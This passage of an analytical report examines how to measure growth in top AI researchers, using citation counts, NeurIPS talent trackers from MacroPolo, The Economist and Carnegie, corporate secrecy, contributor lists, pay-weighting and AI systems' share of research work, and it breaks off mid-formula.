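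The averages depend heavily on a few papers. NAACL and EMNLP have similar medians, but NAACL's average is twice as high, probably because of a 2019 NAACL paper on BERT, a very widely used language model. Ma and colleagues measured the inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if all papers have equal citations and close to 1 if one paper has nearly all of them. It was between 0.6 and 0.8 at all seven conferences, and NeurIPS was often among the most unequal. Citations were most evenly spread around 2019 to 2021 and then became more concentrated again. Such a shift changes the number of people above a high citation threshold even when average citations stay the same.

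Ma and colleagues also tried to measure whether citations keep up with the number of papers. They divided the growth factor of a conference's citations by the growth factor of its papers, so a result of 1.1 means that citations per paper rose by 10%. An analyst needs this ratio to correct for drift. They report that it has been close to 1 for NeurIPS and ICLR since 2016, which would mean little drift, and that it has declined over time at all seven conferences. However, the published values can't all come from this formula, which never gives a negative number, because they include −5.0 for the conference IJCAI in 2016. The average reported for ICLR, 1.61, is also higher than its highest yearly value, 1.38. An analyst would do better to calculate citations per paper directly, with one database and one window.

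### Newcomers, veterans and toolmakers

If new researchers need about two years to attract enough citations to be noticed, a citation count always misses the newest part of the field. In a field that grows by 25% a year and loses nobody, 36% of researchers have joined in the last two years. As long as growth is steady, that share stays constant and the delay doesn't affect the elite's growth rate. If growth jumped to 50% a year, the share would climb to 56%, and the count would initially miss much of the acceleration.

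People who have left the field cause the opposite error. Career totals never fall, so a list with a fixed career threshold keeps growing even if a field stops recruiting. The Stanford-Elsevier list includes scientists who have died, and its *Frequently Asked Questions* points out that a recent paper doesn't prove its author is alive. Dead researchers drop off Clarivate's list only as their papers pass out of the 11-year window. An analyst measuring research effort over time should remove anyone who has stopped publishing, because past citations don't add researcher-years.

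Clarivate tries to give younger researchers a better chance by counting top papers instead of total citations. It compares each paper only with others of the same age. This helps researchers with several highly cited papers but not those with a single famous one, who could still do well under the Stanford-Elsevier rules.

Citation counts depend as much on the kind of work as on the researcher's age. One of the five most cited machine learning papers in Li and colleagues' data describes PyTorch, a software library for building neural networks. The paper on another library, Hugging Face's *Transformers*, is among the top five in language processing. Datasets also attract citations, since everyone who tests a method on one is expected to cite it. Stanford's Fei-Fei Li, who is on the Dongbi list, is best known for ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Good tools and datasets speed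 up a great deal of other research, so their high citation counts are not purely bias. But one heavily used library can put its whole author list above a citation threshold.

Surveys are harder to defend as signs of research progress. According to Clarivate, review articles receive on average four or five times as many citations as ordinary articles. If citations to both kinds follow Pareto distributions that differ only by that factor, with α = 1.5, a review is 8 to 11 times as likely to pass a high threshold. Clarivate therefore checks for researchers with an unusually large share of reviews and favours original work. An analyst can leave surveys out, but must then identify them consistently in every year.

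### Self-citation and manipulation

Researchers can raise their own counts by citing themselves. The obvious remedy is to exclude self-citations, and the Stanford-Elsevier list gives results with and without them. It treats a citation as a self-citation if the two papers share any author, so if one of ten authors later cites the paper, that counts as a self-citation for all ten. As teams grow, more citations meet this definition, so a series that excludes self-citations will slightly understate growth.

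Other ways to inflate citation counts are harder to catch, such as groups agreeing to cite each other or people putting their names on an implausible number of papers. Clarivate looks closely at people who publish several papers a week for long periods and at those who get more than half their citations from co-authors. It dropped mathematics from its list in 2023 because the field has few citations, so a small group could push its own recent papers into the top 1%. Popular areas of AI have far more citations, which probably makes this harder, but a small AI subfield with its own ranking could have the same weakness.

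Stricter screening for manipulation can change the size of a list and its comparison of countries without any change in research. Clarivate excluded about 500 candidates in 2022 and more than 1,000 in 2023. The extra 500 amount to 7% of the 2023 list, far more than the list grows in a typical year. Times Higher Education's *'Hyperprolific authors' omitted from highly cited researcher list* (2025) reported that Clarivate left out hundreds of people that year for "hyper-prolific authorship", most of them based in China. An analyst who screens for manipulation can avoid this distortion by applying the same test to every past year.

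### Are citations a better test than acceptance?

The main reason to prefer citations is that they come from people who had some use for the work. Reviewers' scores barely predicted which accepted papers at NeurIPS 2014 would be cited. A citation count also includes good work that reviewers rejected or that never went to a conference.

Still, a citation is weak evidence of use. An average NeurIPS paper cites 55 works and can hardly depend on all of them. It cites some for background, or because reviewers expect them. Presentation may also affect citations. Rangarajan and Krishnan found that the most cited tenth of NeurIPS papers had slightly more readable abstracts than the least cited tenth, by about two points on a scale of 100. That difference is far too small to explain why some papers have thousands of citations and others have ten. The popularity of a paper's topic is a more serious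 problem.

Citations seem better than conference acceptance for identifying who the top researchers were five years ago, provided the comparison is within a subfield and year. They are no better for measuring how fast the number of top researchers has grown, because the measured growth rate depends so much on the adjustment for citation inflation.

A proposal by Rangarajan and Krishnan could help with both problems. They want NeurIPS to make authors name three core citations, the works without which readers couldn't understand or judge the paper. Counting only those would come closer to measuring which works a paper really depends on, and longer reference lists couldn't inflate the total. Rangarajan and Krishnan suggest a trial at NeurIPS 2027, so even if the conference agrees, the data couldn't show a trend for years.

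## What the talent trackers measured

Talent trackers start with the people who wrote a conference's accepted papers, or a sample of them, and add only biographical information. They therefore can't measure quality any better than conference acceptance does, but they can show the backgrounds of the researchers whose papers were accepted.

MacroPolo, which belonged to the Paulson Institute, built the best-known trackers to inform American debates about immigration and competition with China. For example, MacroPolo estimated in 2020 that the United States would lose 29% of its top-tier AI researchers if it revoked the immigration status of those who came from China. The trackers report little besides shares by country, which are enough for that kind of question.

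### MacroPolo's two samples from NeurIPS 2018

In April 2019 MacroPolo looked up all 113 researchers who wrote the 30 NeurIPS 2018 oral papers. Sixty-eight (60%) worked at American institutions, but only 29% of the 113 had an American undergraduate degree. Ten of the 113 were Chinese nationals; nine were already in the United States, and the tenth was about to start graduate school there.

MacroPolo covered every oral author, so these figures have no sampling error, but the group is so small that a few papers can change the result. An earlier analysis by Jeffrey Ding, which MacroPolo cites, found that 14% of the 2017 oral authors were of Chinese origin, compared with 9% in 2018. Among 113 people, that difference is about six authors, or one or two papers.

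The other 3,824 authors were too many to look up one by one, so for its May 2019 study MacroPolo picked out the 1,087 with Chinese surnames and researched a random sample of 69 of them. It assigned each person to the country where they went to high school, or to the country of their undergraduate degree if it couldn't find the high school. It assigned employers to the country of their headquarters, so a researcher at Microsoft's laboratory in Beijing counted as working for an American institution.

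MacroPolo estimated from the sample that 955 of the 1,087 were Chinese-born, which is 88% of them and 25% of all 3,824 authors. Its margin of error was 7.8 percentage points. Applied to the 88%, that gives a range of 870 to 1,040 people, or 23% to 27% of all authors.

The findings about careers are much less certain. MacroPolo reported that 59% of the Chinese-born authors worked at American institutions and 33% at Chinese ones, but the sample included only about 61 Chinese-born people, so the margin of error on the 59% is about 12 percentage points. It also reported that 78% of those who had finished graduate school in the United States had stayed. That figure represents 11 of 14 people, and MacroPolo put its margin of error at 22 points.

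### The Global AI Talent Tracker

The first edition of MacroPolo's *Global AI Talent Tracker*, in 2020, covered authors from every country. It sampled 675 of the roughly 5,000 people with papers at NeurIPS 2019 and used the undergraduate degree as a stand-in for country of origin. By this measure, 29% of the authors came from China and 20% from the United States. American institutions employed 59% of the authors, and Chinese institutions employed 11%. Among authors with Chinese undergraduate degrees, 56% were in the United States and about a third were in China.

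The tracker's figures on institutions used the location of the employer's headquarters, while its figures on where Chinese graduates ended up used the person's own location. A Microsoft researcher in Beijing would count toward the United States under the first rule and toward China under the second. An analyst who combines figures from different trackers should therefore check which rule each one uses.

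Version 2.0 repeated the exercise with NeurIPS 2022. The share of authors with Chinese undergraduate degrees rose to 47%. MacroPolo also found that 42% of authors worked outside the country of their undergraduate degree, which it called a 13-point fall since 2019. That implies a 2019 figure of 55%, but the first edition reported 53%.

The top-20% label is based on an acceptance rate for papers, not people. Version 2.0 also has figures for a "top ~2%", which probably refers to papers that the conference singled out. That would be about 208 of the 10,411 papers submitted in 2022. By Paper Copilot's counts for 2019, orals alone were 0.5% of submissions, and orals and spotlights together were 3%. The "top 1%" in the 2018 study meant oral authors only. Analysts should therefore check which presentations MacroPolo's elite figures include before treating different years as one series.

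### Two studies of NeurIPS 2025

MacroPolo closed in 2025, and two other organisations have since repeated its study. The Economist's *China is winning the AI talent race* (2026) used AI and manual searches to trace the education of the almost 4,000 people who wrote 600 randomly chosen papers from NeurIPS 2025. It found that 51% had started out in China and 12% in the United States. Nine of the ten universities that had produced the most authors were Chinese, and Tsinghua University produced 4% of all authors.

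The second study is the Carnegie Endowment's *Who's Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?*, which Damien Ma and Binyi Yang published in September 2026. With the help of AI tools, they covered more than 10,000 of the conference's 25,677 authors, or about 40%. They put the share with Chinese undergraduate degrees at 57% and with American ones at 13%.

| | 2019 | 2022 | 2025, The Economist | 2025, Carnegie Endowment |
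|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authors with a Chinese undergraduate degree | 29% | 47% | 51% | 57% |
| Authors working in China or for Chinese institutions | 11% | 28% | 37% | 41% |
| Authors working in the US or for American institutions | 59% | 42% | 32% | 34% |
| Chinese graduates working in China | 34% | 58% | 68% | 69% |

The two 2025 studies agree closely on the share of Chinese graduates who stay in China, but they differ by six percentage points on the share of authors who are Chinese graduates. Missing data might explain the gap, if The Economist couldn't find a first degree for about a tenth of its authors but kept them in the total, and Carnegie left such people out. Removing that tenth would raise The Economist's 51% to Carnegie's 57%, and its 12% for American degrees to Carnegie's 13%.

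The figures for 2022 also depend on the source. The table gives the American share of employment that year as 42%, from an account in which one of the first tracker's authors describes the original study, but the Carnegie Endowment gives 46%. The American share therefore fell by 12 points between 2022 and 2025 if both figures come from Carnegie, but by eight if the 2022 figure comes from the older account. An analyst measuring the change should take both years from one source.

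Carnegie also reports that in 2025 the United States had a net gain of 2,145 researchers and China a net loss of 1,729. These figures match the difference between the number of people in Carnegie's sample who work in each country and the number who took their first degree there. For example, about 34% of the sample works in the United States and 13% took their first degree there, and the difference, 21% of 10,000 people, is about 2,100. The figures therefore describe moves over whole careers, some of them decades ago, rather than migration in a single year. Estimating the totals for all 25,677 authors would mean multiplying these figures by about 2.5.

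MacroPolo's *Regional Dives*, a page of regional breakdowns, carried a notice that no new work would appear on the archived site. The archive's web address now hosts a misleading, unsigned imitation called MacroPolo Archive, which offers *The Global AI Talent Tracker*, "Version 3.0". Its figures contradict the genuine studies, and the share of Chinese-trained researchers on its home page, *Mapping AI's Global Landscape*, differs from the share in its tracker. Analysts shouldn't use its data. The tracker is easy to confuse with Carnegie's study, which is also labelled "v3.0".

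### How much sampling error matters

If a sample consists of *n* people drawn independently, and a share *p* of them have some characteristic, the 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

For 29% of a sample of 675 people, the margin of error is 3.4 percentage points, so the true share of Chinese graduates at NeurIPS 2019 was probably between about 26% and 32%.

But the 675 people may not have been drawn independently. *Global AI Talent Flows* (2021), a blog post about the tracker, describes them as the people who wrote a randomly chosen set of papers. *Mapping AI's Talent Pipeline*, a news item, reports that MacroPolo chose individual authors at random. Co-authors often work in the same laboratory and may have studied in the same country, so drawing four people from one paper provides less information than drawing four from different papers.

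The usual correction multiplies the margin by √(1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*), where *m* is the number of authors per paper and *ρ* measures how alike co-authors are. *ρ* is 0 if co-authors are no more alike than randomly chosen authors and 1 if they always come from the same country. The table assumes four authors per paper. Its last column gives the margin for the change from 29% in 2019 to 47% in 2022, assuming the second sample was about as large as the first.

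| Similarity of co-authors (*ρ*) | Margin on the 29% | Margin on the change to 47% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.4 points | 5.1 points |
| 0.3 | 4.7 points | 7.0 points |
| 0.5 | 5.4 points | 8.0 points |
| 1 | 6.8 points | 10.2 points |

The observed rise of 18 points is far too large to be sampling error, even if co-authors always shared a country. The same is true of the rise in the share of Chinese graduates who work in China, from about a third in 2019 to more than two thirds in 2025.

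Many smaller changes are less certain. The Carnegie Endowment reports that the share of US-based authors with Chinese undergraduate degrees rose by four points between 2022 and 2025, but it isn't clear that the share changed. KrASIA's *Chinese AI researchers in US torn between promise, politics* puts the 2022 share at 38%, and The Economist found 35% in 2025, which would be a fall of three points. If MacroPolo's 2022 sample included about 280 people at American institutions, the 38% has a margin of error of nearly six points before any correction for co-authors.

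Comparisons involving small groups are even less reliable. Carnegie reports 46 Chinese-educated researchers in the United States for every American-educated researcher in China in 2022, and 30 for every one in 2025. In a sample of about 675, a ratio of 46 to 1 would mean roughly 110 to 120 Chinese-educated researchers in the United States and two or three American-educated researchers in China. One more American-educated researcher in China would have changed the ratio to about 30 to 1.

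MacroPolo warned that its sample had fewer than 35 people from the whole Middle East. On the same page, it reported that Japan had lost 85% of its top-tier talent since 2019 and Singapore 65%. A country with 15 people in one sample could easily have had 8 or 22 in another, so such figures might be poor evidence about the country itself. By 2025, two Singaporean universities were among Carnegie's top 20 institutions.

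A larger sample reduces sampling error but not errors in method. The Economist's 51% has a margin of error of about 1.5 points if its 4,000 authors were independent, and about four points if each paper's authors all came from the same country. Neither margin is large enough to explain the six-point gap with Carnegie's 57%, so the two studies must differ in how they traced or counted people.

### Following the same people for six years

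Each edition of the tracker samples different people, so comparing editions can't show whether a change comes from researchers moving or from new ones arriving. Sheehan and Zhuang (2025), in *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?*, returned to the 2019 sample to find out. Of its 675 researchers, 100 had a Chinese undergraduate degree and worked or studied at an American institution in 2019. Six years later, 87 were still at American institutions, ten were at Chinese ones and three were elsewhere.

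The sample is only 100 people, so the 87% has a margin of error of about seven points, but most of these researchers clearly stayed. The growing share of Chinese graduates who work in China must therefore come largely from newer authors, many of whom never left. According to The Economist, the share of Chinese NeurIPS authors with foreign graduate degrees who had gone back to China also rose, from 12% in 2019 to 28% in 2025.

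In the follow-up, 41 of the 87 people who stayed worked for companies, 40 were professors and six were doctoral students or postdoctoral researchers. Many had moved from universities into industry since 2019. Sheehan and Zhuang tracked employers, not publications, so some of the 41 may have done research every year without appearing at NeurIPS again. A count of each year's authors would leave out those researcher-years.

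### Could incentives explain China's rise?

The Economist cautions that NeurIPS may not represent the whole field. Chinese researchers may have stronger reasons to present there, because universities often expect the people they promote to have papers at top conferences. China's preference for open models may also encourage its researchers to publish, while leading American researchers increasingly work in secretive laboratories.

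As with errors in reviewing, such differences can explain China's rise only if they have changed over time. They probably have, since American companies have become more secretive, but the change would have to be enormous to account for the whole rise. Of every 100 authors in The Economist's sample, 51 are Chinese graduates and 49 are not. For the 51 to make up only 29% of the total, as Chinese graduates did in 2019, there would have to be about 125 others instead of 49. That would mean about three fifths of the researchers educated outside China had stopped publishing at NeurIPS, with no similar loss among Chinese graduates.

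A smaller loss would have little effect. If a third of the American-educated researchers who would once have published at NeurIPS had instead joined secretive companies and stopped publishing, counting them would lower the Chinese share from 51% to 48%. China's rise is therefore probably mostly real, at least among people who do the kind of research that conferences accept. The trackers are a weaker guide to who builds the most advanced models, because much of that work is unpublished.

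### Turning shares into growth rates

A group's share of authors doesn't show how fast the group is growing. If the share of American-educated authors falls from 20% to 13%, their number may still have doubled or tripled. To get the number of people, an analyst has to multiply each year's share by the total number of authors that year.

MacroPolo did this once, for Chinese graduates only. Its *China’s AI Talent Base Is Growing, and then Leaving* (2019) estimated that about 2,800 of the 15,616 authors accepted by NeurIPS over ten years had studied in China, with a margin of 10%. The annual number rose from about 100 in 2009 to nearly 1,000 in 2018, or about 29% a year. Estimates for smaller groups were less precise, with margins of 19% for those working outside China and 23% for those in the United States.

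The worldwide totals for 2019 and 2025 come from different sources. *Global AI Talent Flows* puts the number of authors in 2019 at about 5,000, close to the 5,100 estimated earlier from submission figures. Carnegie's total of 25,677 for 2025 would imply growth of 31% a year, but it probably includes the tracks for datasets and position papers, because Carnegie counted 5,823 papers and the main track had only 5,290. Reducing the number of authors in proportion to the number of papers gives about 23,300 and growth of 29% a year, almost the same as the 28% estimated earlier from papers and team sizes. Growth would be about 31% a year if the 2019 total was 4,500, and 27% if it was 5,500.

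Growth calculated from MacroPolo's 2018 total to Carnegie's 2025 total may be too low, because the first may count places on author lists and the second people. MacroPolo's two groups of authors at NeurIPS 2018 add up to 3,937, or 3.9 for each of the 1,011 papers. That is about the average length of the oral papers' author lists, so MacroPolo may have counted a person with three papers three times. Carnegie's total for 2025 is only 4.4 authors per paper, although the papers in The Economist's sample had more than six, which suggests that Carnegie counted each person once.

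The next table applies MacroPolo's shares for 2019 and Carnegie's for 2025 to the totals of 5,000 and 23,300.

| Country of undergraduate degree | Authors in 2019 | Authors in 2025 | Growth a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 1,450 | 13,300 | 45% |
| United States | 1,000 | 3,000 | 20% |
| Elsewhere | 2,550 | 7,000 | 18% |
| **All** | 5,000 | 23,300 | 29% |

Sampling error in the 2019 shares affects the rows for individual countries but not the total. If the Chinese share that year was really 24%, the number of Chinese graduates grew by 49% a year; if it was 34%, the number grew by 41% a year. Using The Economist's 51% for 2025 instead of Carnegie's 57% lowers the central estimate of annual growth from 45% to 42%.

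Chinese graduates account for nearly two thirds of the added authors, and without them the total would have grown by only 19% a year. A forecaster therefore needs to know how many of them are new researchers and how many already worked in AI but had not published at NeurIPS. If half of the Chinese graduates in the 2025 group would not have published there under 2019's incentives, the comparable number of authors grew by about 22% a year instead of 29%.

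## Finding the researchers and work that publications miss

Researchers who do important work inside a company but publish nothing are missing from author lists, citation counts and talent trackers' samples. Like reviewers' mistakes, these omissions distort the measured growth in the number of top researchers only if the missing share changes. That share has probably risen, because AI research has moved into companies and those companies have become more secretive.

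### What happens when researchers join companies

*Attention (And Money) Is All You Need* (Akcigit, Chikis and colleagues, 2026) linked publication records to US employment records for 42,000 AI researchers. Companies employed 48% of them in 2001 and 68% in 2019, but the companies' share of AI papers rose only from 27% to 32%. By these figures, the average company researcher wrote 40% as many papers as the average academic in 2001 and 22% as many in 2019.

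Researchers who moved permanently from a university to a company wrote 65% fewer papers a year, and their chance of publishing anything in a given year fell by 30 percentage points. Their patents rose more than sixfold. For a count of people, the lower chance of publishing matters more than the drop in papers, because one paper is enough to be counted. Counting over a longer period includes many of those who publish occasionally, but not those who stop publishing altogether. If someone's chance of publishing falls from 60% a year to 30%, their chance of publishing at least one paper in five years falls only from 99% to 83%, assuming that the years are independent.

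*The Race between Academia and Industry for AI Researchers* (Miserocchi, Noray and Wu, 2026) found a similar drop among people who joined Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, IBM, Meta or Microsoft. Five years after the move, they were publishing 46% fewer AI papers than researchers who had taken tenure-track jobs. Miserocchi and colleagues estimate that about 1,050 AI papers a year are missing as a result. That is a fifth of the number of papers NeurIPS accepted in 2025, though the missing papers would have been spread over many conferences. The estimate could be too high, since the movers had published unusually fast just before they left, perhaps to attract offers. The movers also produced more highly cited AI papers than before, so a citation threshold may miss fewer of these researchers than a count of accepted authors does.

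Having a paper accepted at a top conference can make researchers more likely to be missed by later counts, because it can lead them to join firms where they may publish less. Miserocchi and colleagues compared first-time ICLR authors whose papers were accepted with similar authors whose papers were rejected. Acceptance raised the chance of moving to one of the six firms by 3 percentage points after a year and by 4.5 to 6.7 points in the next two years. On its own, this has a small effect on the count. If one accepted author in 20 moved because of the acceptance and became 30 percentage points less likely to publish, the next year's count would lose 1.5% of the group.

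### Secrecy since 2022

These studies provide little evidence about the most recent years. Akcigit and colleagues' employment figures end in 2019, and Miserocchi and colleagues' data end in 2023. The six firms also don't include OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, or Anthropic, which makes the Claude models.

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) uses a list of notable AI models compiled by the research organisation Epoch AI. Companies working alone produced 87 of the 95 notable models of 2025, and universities working alone produced one. OpenAI accounted for 19, Google for 12 and Anthropic for seven. Developers released 80 of the 95 without their training code, whereas in 2020 about as many models came with open training code as without it. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have also stopped disclosing the size and training data of several of their largest models.

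A company that withholds code may still publish papers, and there seems to be no public count of each company's papers over time that would show how far publication has fallen. The loss is certainly uneven. Google had the second most author affiliations at NeurIPS 2025, after Tsinghua University, according to figures reported by KrASIA, and a researcher from Alibaba's Qwen team led one of the top papers. *From Beijing to San Francisco* (Praas, Spanz and colleagues, 2025) analysed the affiliations on all the papers accepted that year and found that many leading authors now combine a university post with one at a major AI company. They are still counted through their university work, even if their company work is secret.

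The next table shows how growing secrecy would distort a publication-based count of top researchers over time. It assumes that the true number of top researchers grows by 30% a year and that the share who don't publish rises from 10% in 2022 to 25% in 2025, then stays there.

| Year | True elite | Share unpublished | Counted | Measured growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 1,000 | 10% | 900 | |
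| 2023 | 1,300 | 15% | 1,105 | 23% |
| 2024 | 1,690 | 20% | 1,352 | 22% |
| 2025 | 2,197 | 25% | 1,648 | 22% |
| 2026 | 2,856 | 25% | 2,142 | 30% |

The only change was in how the top researchers published, but an analyst who saw the last column alone might conclude that their work had slowed for three years and then recovered.

Author counts also miss engineers, many of whom have never published. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* divides the work of building a leading model into research and engineering, which includes writing code, setting up infrastructure and overseeing training. Even Akcigit and colleagues' employment data leave out engineers with no papers, because the data include people only after their first publication. If progress has come to depend more on engineering, author counts miss a growing part of the effort.

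### Contributor lists

When a company releases a model, it often publishes a list of the people who worked on it. These lists include people who write no conference papers, so they seem like a natural way to find researchers whom publication counts miss.

The most detailed study of such lists is about DeepSeek, a Chinese company whose R1 model drew worldwide attention in January 2025. In *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation*, Zegart and Johnston (2025) used OpenAlex to look up the 223 people credited on the company's first five papers. In June 2026 the Hoover Institution, a think tank at Stanford, published their update, which covers seven papers.

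| | 2025 study | 2026 update |
|---|---|---|
| People credited | 223 | 356 |
| Credited on every paper | 31 | 31 |
| Median citations | 249 | 681 |
| Only ever affiliated with Chinese institutions | 111 of 201 (55%) | 145 of 271 (54%) |
| Ever affiliated with a US institution | 49 | 80 |

The list grew by 60%, but it is cumulative, so it would grow even if the company's staff didn't. The number of people on every paper, 31, is more informative. Anyone on all seven papers was also on the first five, so the 31 must be the same people, and DeepSeek was still crediting its whole core group in April 2026. Most of the researchers who had worked in more than one country ended up in China (70% in the update).

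The Hoover Institution attributes some of the rise in citations to how quickly other researchers took up DeepSeek's own 2025 papers. Everyone credited on those papers gains the same citations, including people who did no research. The list for DeepSeek's V3 model has 197 names, and the company listed 148 of them under research and engineering. The others mostly labelled data or worked in business and compliance. Someone who worked in compliance could therefore pass a threshold of 100 citations within months.

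DeepSeek also changed its categories from paper to paper. Its first paper named 53 people in business, compliance, data labelling and design without listing them as authors, but 40 of them became authors of later papers. The R1 paper dropped these categories and marked 18 of 194 people as core contributors. An analyst who counted only core contributors would get 18, compared with 148 using the previous paper's labels.

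Names are harder to match in these lists than at conferences because the lists have no profile numbers. Zegart and Johnston's results place some DeepSeek contributors at Boston Children's Hospital and the drug company Otsuka. These are probably different people with the same names, and such mismatches would inflate the citation figures and the number of people with foreign experience. The Economist looked only at R1's core contributors and found that none had a degree from outside China.

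OpenAI's lists have the same weaknesses. The December 2024 document describing its o1 model lists 265 authors. The Economist counted 483 contributors to GPT-5, released eight months later, but they include marketing, design and leadership staff. The second list is 82% longer, but much of the increase could come from a more generous rule about whom to credit. Citations on the o1 list are also very unequal, with an average of 4,403 and a median of 338, so a few well-known researchers account for most of the total.

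Contributor lists are most useful for estimating how many people conferences miss. An analyst could calculate what share of the people a company lists under research and engineering had no paper at NeurIPS, ICML or ICLR in the same year.

### Staff numbers and pay

A count of each company's research staff would be simpler, but the leading companies don't seem to publish one regularly, and their total staff numbers include sales and support. DeepSeek listed 148 people under research and engineering at the end of 2024, which is one of the few dated public figures, but it comes from a list of credits, not a payroll. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that outside evaluators from the nonprofit METR saw staffing data at Anthropic in 2026. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic could redact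 any non-public information and redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

Bloom and colleagues calculate an effective number of researchers by dividing research spending by the wage of skilled workers. If a company spends $1 billion on research and a skilled worker costs $200,000 a year, the company has 5,000 effective researchers, whether it employs 5,000 people at that wage or 2,500 at twice that wage. The method includes engineers and people who never publish, and it weights them by pay, which reflects the judgement of employers who can see their unpublished work.

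The wage has to come from outside the group being measured, because dividing a company's total pay by its own average pay only gives its headcount. The spending figure also has to exclude computing, or money spent on chips will be counted as money spent on researchers.

When applied to individuals, the method weights each researcher by pay. Akcigit and colleagues report that the typical male AI researcher in industry earned about $158,000 a year in 2011–2021, in 2015 dollars. The table shows several levels of pay as multiples of that figure, without adjusting for inflation since 2015.

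| Annual pay | Equivalent number of typical researchers |
|---|---|
| $392,000 (top 1% in universities, 2021) | 2.5 |
| $1.94 million (top 1% in companies, 2021) | 12 |
| $10 million | 63 |
| $100 million | 633 |

In an undated report from NeurIPS, The Information mentioned OpenAI pay packages of up to $10 million. Press reports about Meta's recruiting in 2025 described offers of $100 million or more. Packages often cover several years, but $100 million spread over four years would still count as 158 researchers.

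Such offers could overwhelm an effort series. Suppose a field has 1,000 researchers who each earn $200,000, and then ten of them have their pay raised to $100 million a year. Total pay rises from $200 million to about $1.2 billion. Dividing total pay by an outside wage of $200,000, the effective number of researchers rises from 1,000 to 5,990, although nobody has joined the field or changed what they do.

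Pay is a poor weight for measuring growth in research effort, at least during a bidding war. High pay may be rational for a company without measuring research ability. If a company spends $10 billion on computing and one person can make that computing 1% more productive, the person is worth $100 million to the company. The same person would have been worth far less when computing budgets were small. Pay also depends on the employer. Researchers who moved from universities to companies earned 63% more than similar people who changed jobs within academia, so a pay-weighted series would show a large increase in effort every time someone left a university for a company.

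### Adding the missing people back

An analyst without good data on unpublished researchers can still test how much they could matter. The earlier estimates were 5,000 main-track authors at NeurIPS 2019 and 23,300 at NeurIPS 2025. Suppose another 500 people in 2019 were good enough to be counted but didn't publish. For 2025, a low assumption is 2,000 such people (200 at each of ten companies), and a high one is 10,000 (1,000 at each).

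The same test works for the much smaller group with an oral presentation, which had 113 people in 2018 and roughly 530 in 2025. Here the test adds 10 missing people in 2018 and either 100 or 500 in 2025, though all of these additions are guesses.

| | First year | 2025 | Growth a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Main-track authors, from 2019** | 5,000 | 23,300 | 29% |
| Low assumption | 5,500 | 25,300 | 29% |
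| High assumption | 5,500 | 33,300 | 35% |
| **Oral authors, from 2018** | 113 | 530 | 25% |
| Low assumption | 123 | 630 | 26% |
| High assumption | 123 | 1,030 | 35% |

The low assumption leaves the growth of main-track authors unchanged, because missing people make up 9% of the corrected total in 2019 and 8% in 2025. Under the high assumption, the missing share reaches 30%, but spread over six years, this changes annual growth by only about six percentage points.

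The stricter count is far more sensitive to missing people. Counting 50 missing people at each of ten companies would raise its growth rate by ten points. If secretive companies are keenest to hire the strongest researchers, making the test stricter to get closer to the real elite also makes the count less complete.

### Research done by AI systems

All these corrections add people, but some of the missing researchers are now AI systems. An OpenAI researcher interviewed for Palazzolo's *OpenAI Researcher Says GPT-5.6 is Better at AI Research* rated the company's GPT-5.6 model above most human interns at AI research. Because NeurIPS doesn't allow AI systems as authors, a count of its authors would include an intern who helped with a paper but not a model that did the same work.

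The most specific figures come from Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which proposed a set of public indicators in September 2026. It estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. (KSL's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, a Reuters report, gives the starting point as 1% in March.) Claude at least collaborated on more than 90% of the work, but did none of the measured work entirely on its own.

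IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) reports that Anthropic sampled about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July and sorted them into a tree of 542 categories. Claude investigated how staff carried out each kind of task, and a separate Claude model rated AI's role on a scale from none to full autonomy. "Leading" means that the AI does most of a task from high-level instructions while people supervise. Because Claude models did both the investigating and the rating, any shared tendency to overrate or underrate AI's role would affect the result.

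The 26% can't be converted directly into extra staff. If work led by Claude took no human time, the same staff could do 1/(1 − 0.26) = 1.35 times as much work, equivalent to hiring 35% more people in half a year. The true multiplier could be lower, because supervising Claude takes time, or higher, because Claude also helps with the other 74%. AI also changes what work a company does, as a commenter on Redwood Research's blog points out. If Claude runs thousands of experiments that no human would have had time for, its share of the work rises without replacing any human effort.

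Counting the agents themselves as researchers would be worse. Anthropic had about 30,000 running on its main internal platform at any one time in August, according to KSL, so one company would have more researchers than NeurIPS 2025 had authors (25,677).

METR instead measured progress, examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing about 15 employees over 11 weeks. According to Lorica's summary, Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its previous pace, and METR tentatively attributed 80% of the acceleration to AI assistance. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives the comparison period as March 2024 to October 2025 and the uncertainty range as about 1.3 to 3 times. The estimate falls to 1.4 times when models from other companies are included. Much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, which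 may not represent messier work.

Taken at face value, METR's central figures mean that AI raised the pace of progress by a factor of about 1.8. Converting that into research effort requires knowing how much progress speeds up when researchers work faster. Suppose the pace of progress is proportional to *L*^β, where *L* is the factor by which AI speeds up everyone's work and β is below 1 because other things, such as computing, also limit progress. The value of *L* that would double the pace of progress determines β.

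Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* guesses that a fivefold speed-up would be enough, and understands the figure in the AI Futures Project's forecasting model to be about eight. Anthropic had implied that a speed-up of about 40 times would be needed. The last column of the table shows the speed-up each figure implies if progress is 1.8 times as fast.

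| Speed-up needed to double progress | β | Speed-up implied by 1.8 times the progress |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.43 | 4 |
| 8 | 0.33 | 6 |
| 40 | 0.19 | 23 |

So the same company in the same year could have 1.35, 4 or 23 times the effort of its human staff, depending on the method. The lowest figure comes from the share of tasks that AI leads, and the highest from an assumption that faster work does little for progress. None of these figures is reliable enough to convert into a number of people and add to an elite series.

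The problem can still be written in the notation used earlier for weighted counts. If AI multiplies everyone's work by *A*(*t*) in year *t*, then

*E*(*t*) = *A*(*t*) × Σᵢ *w*ᵢ(*t*)

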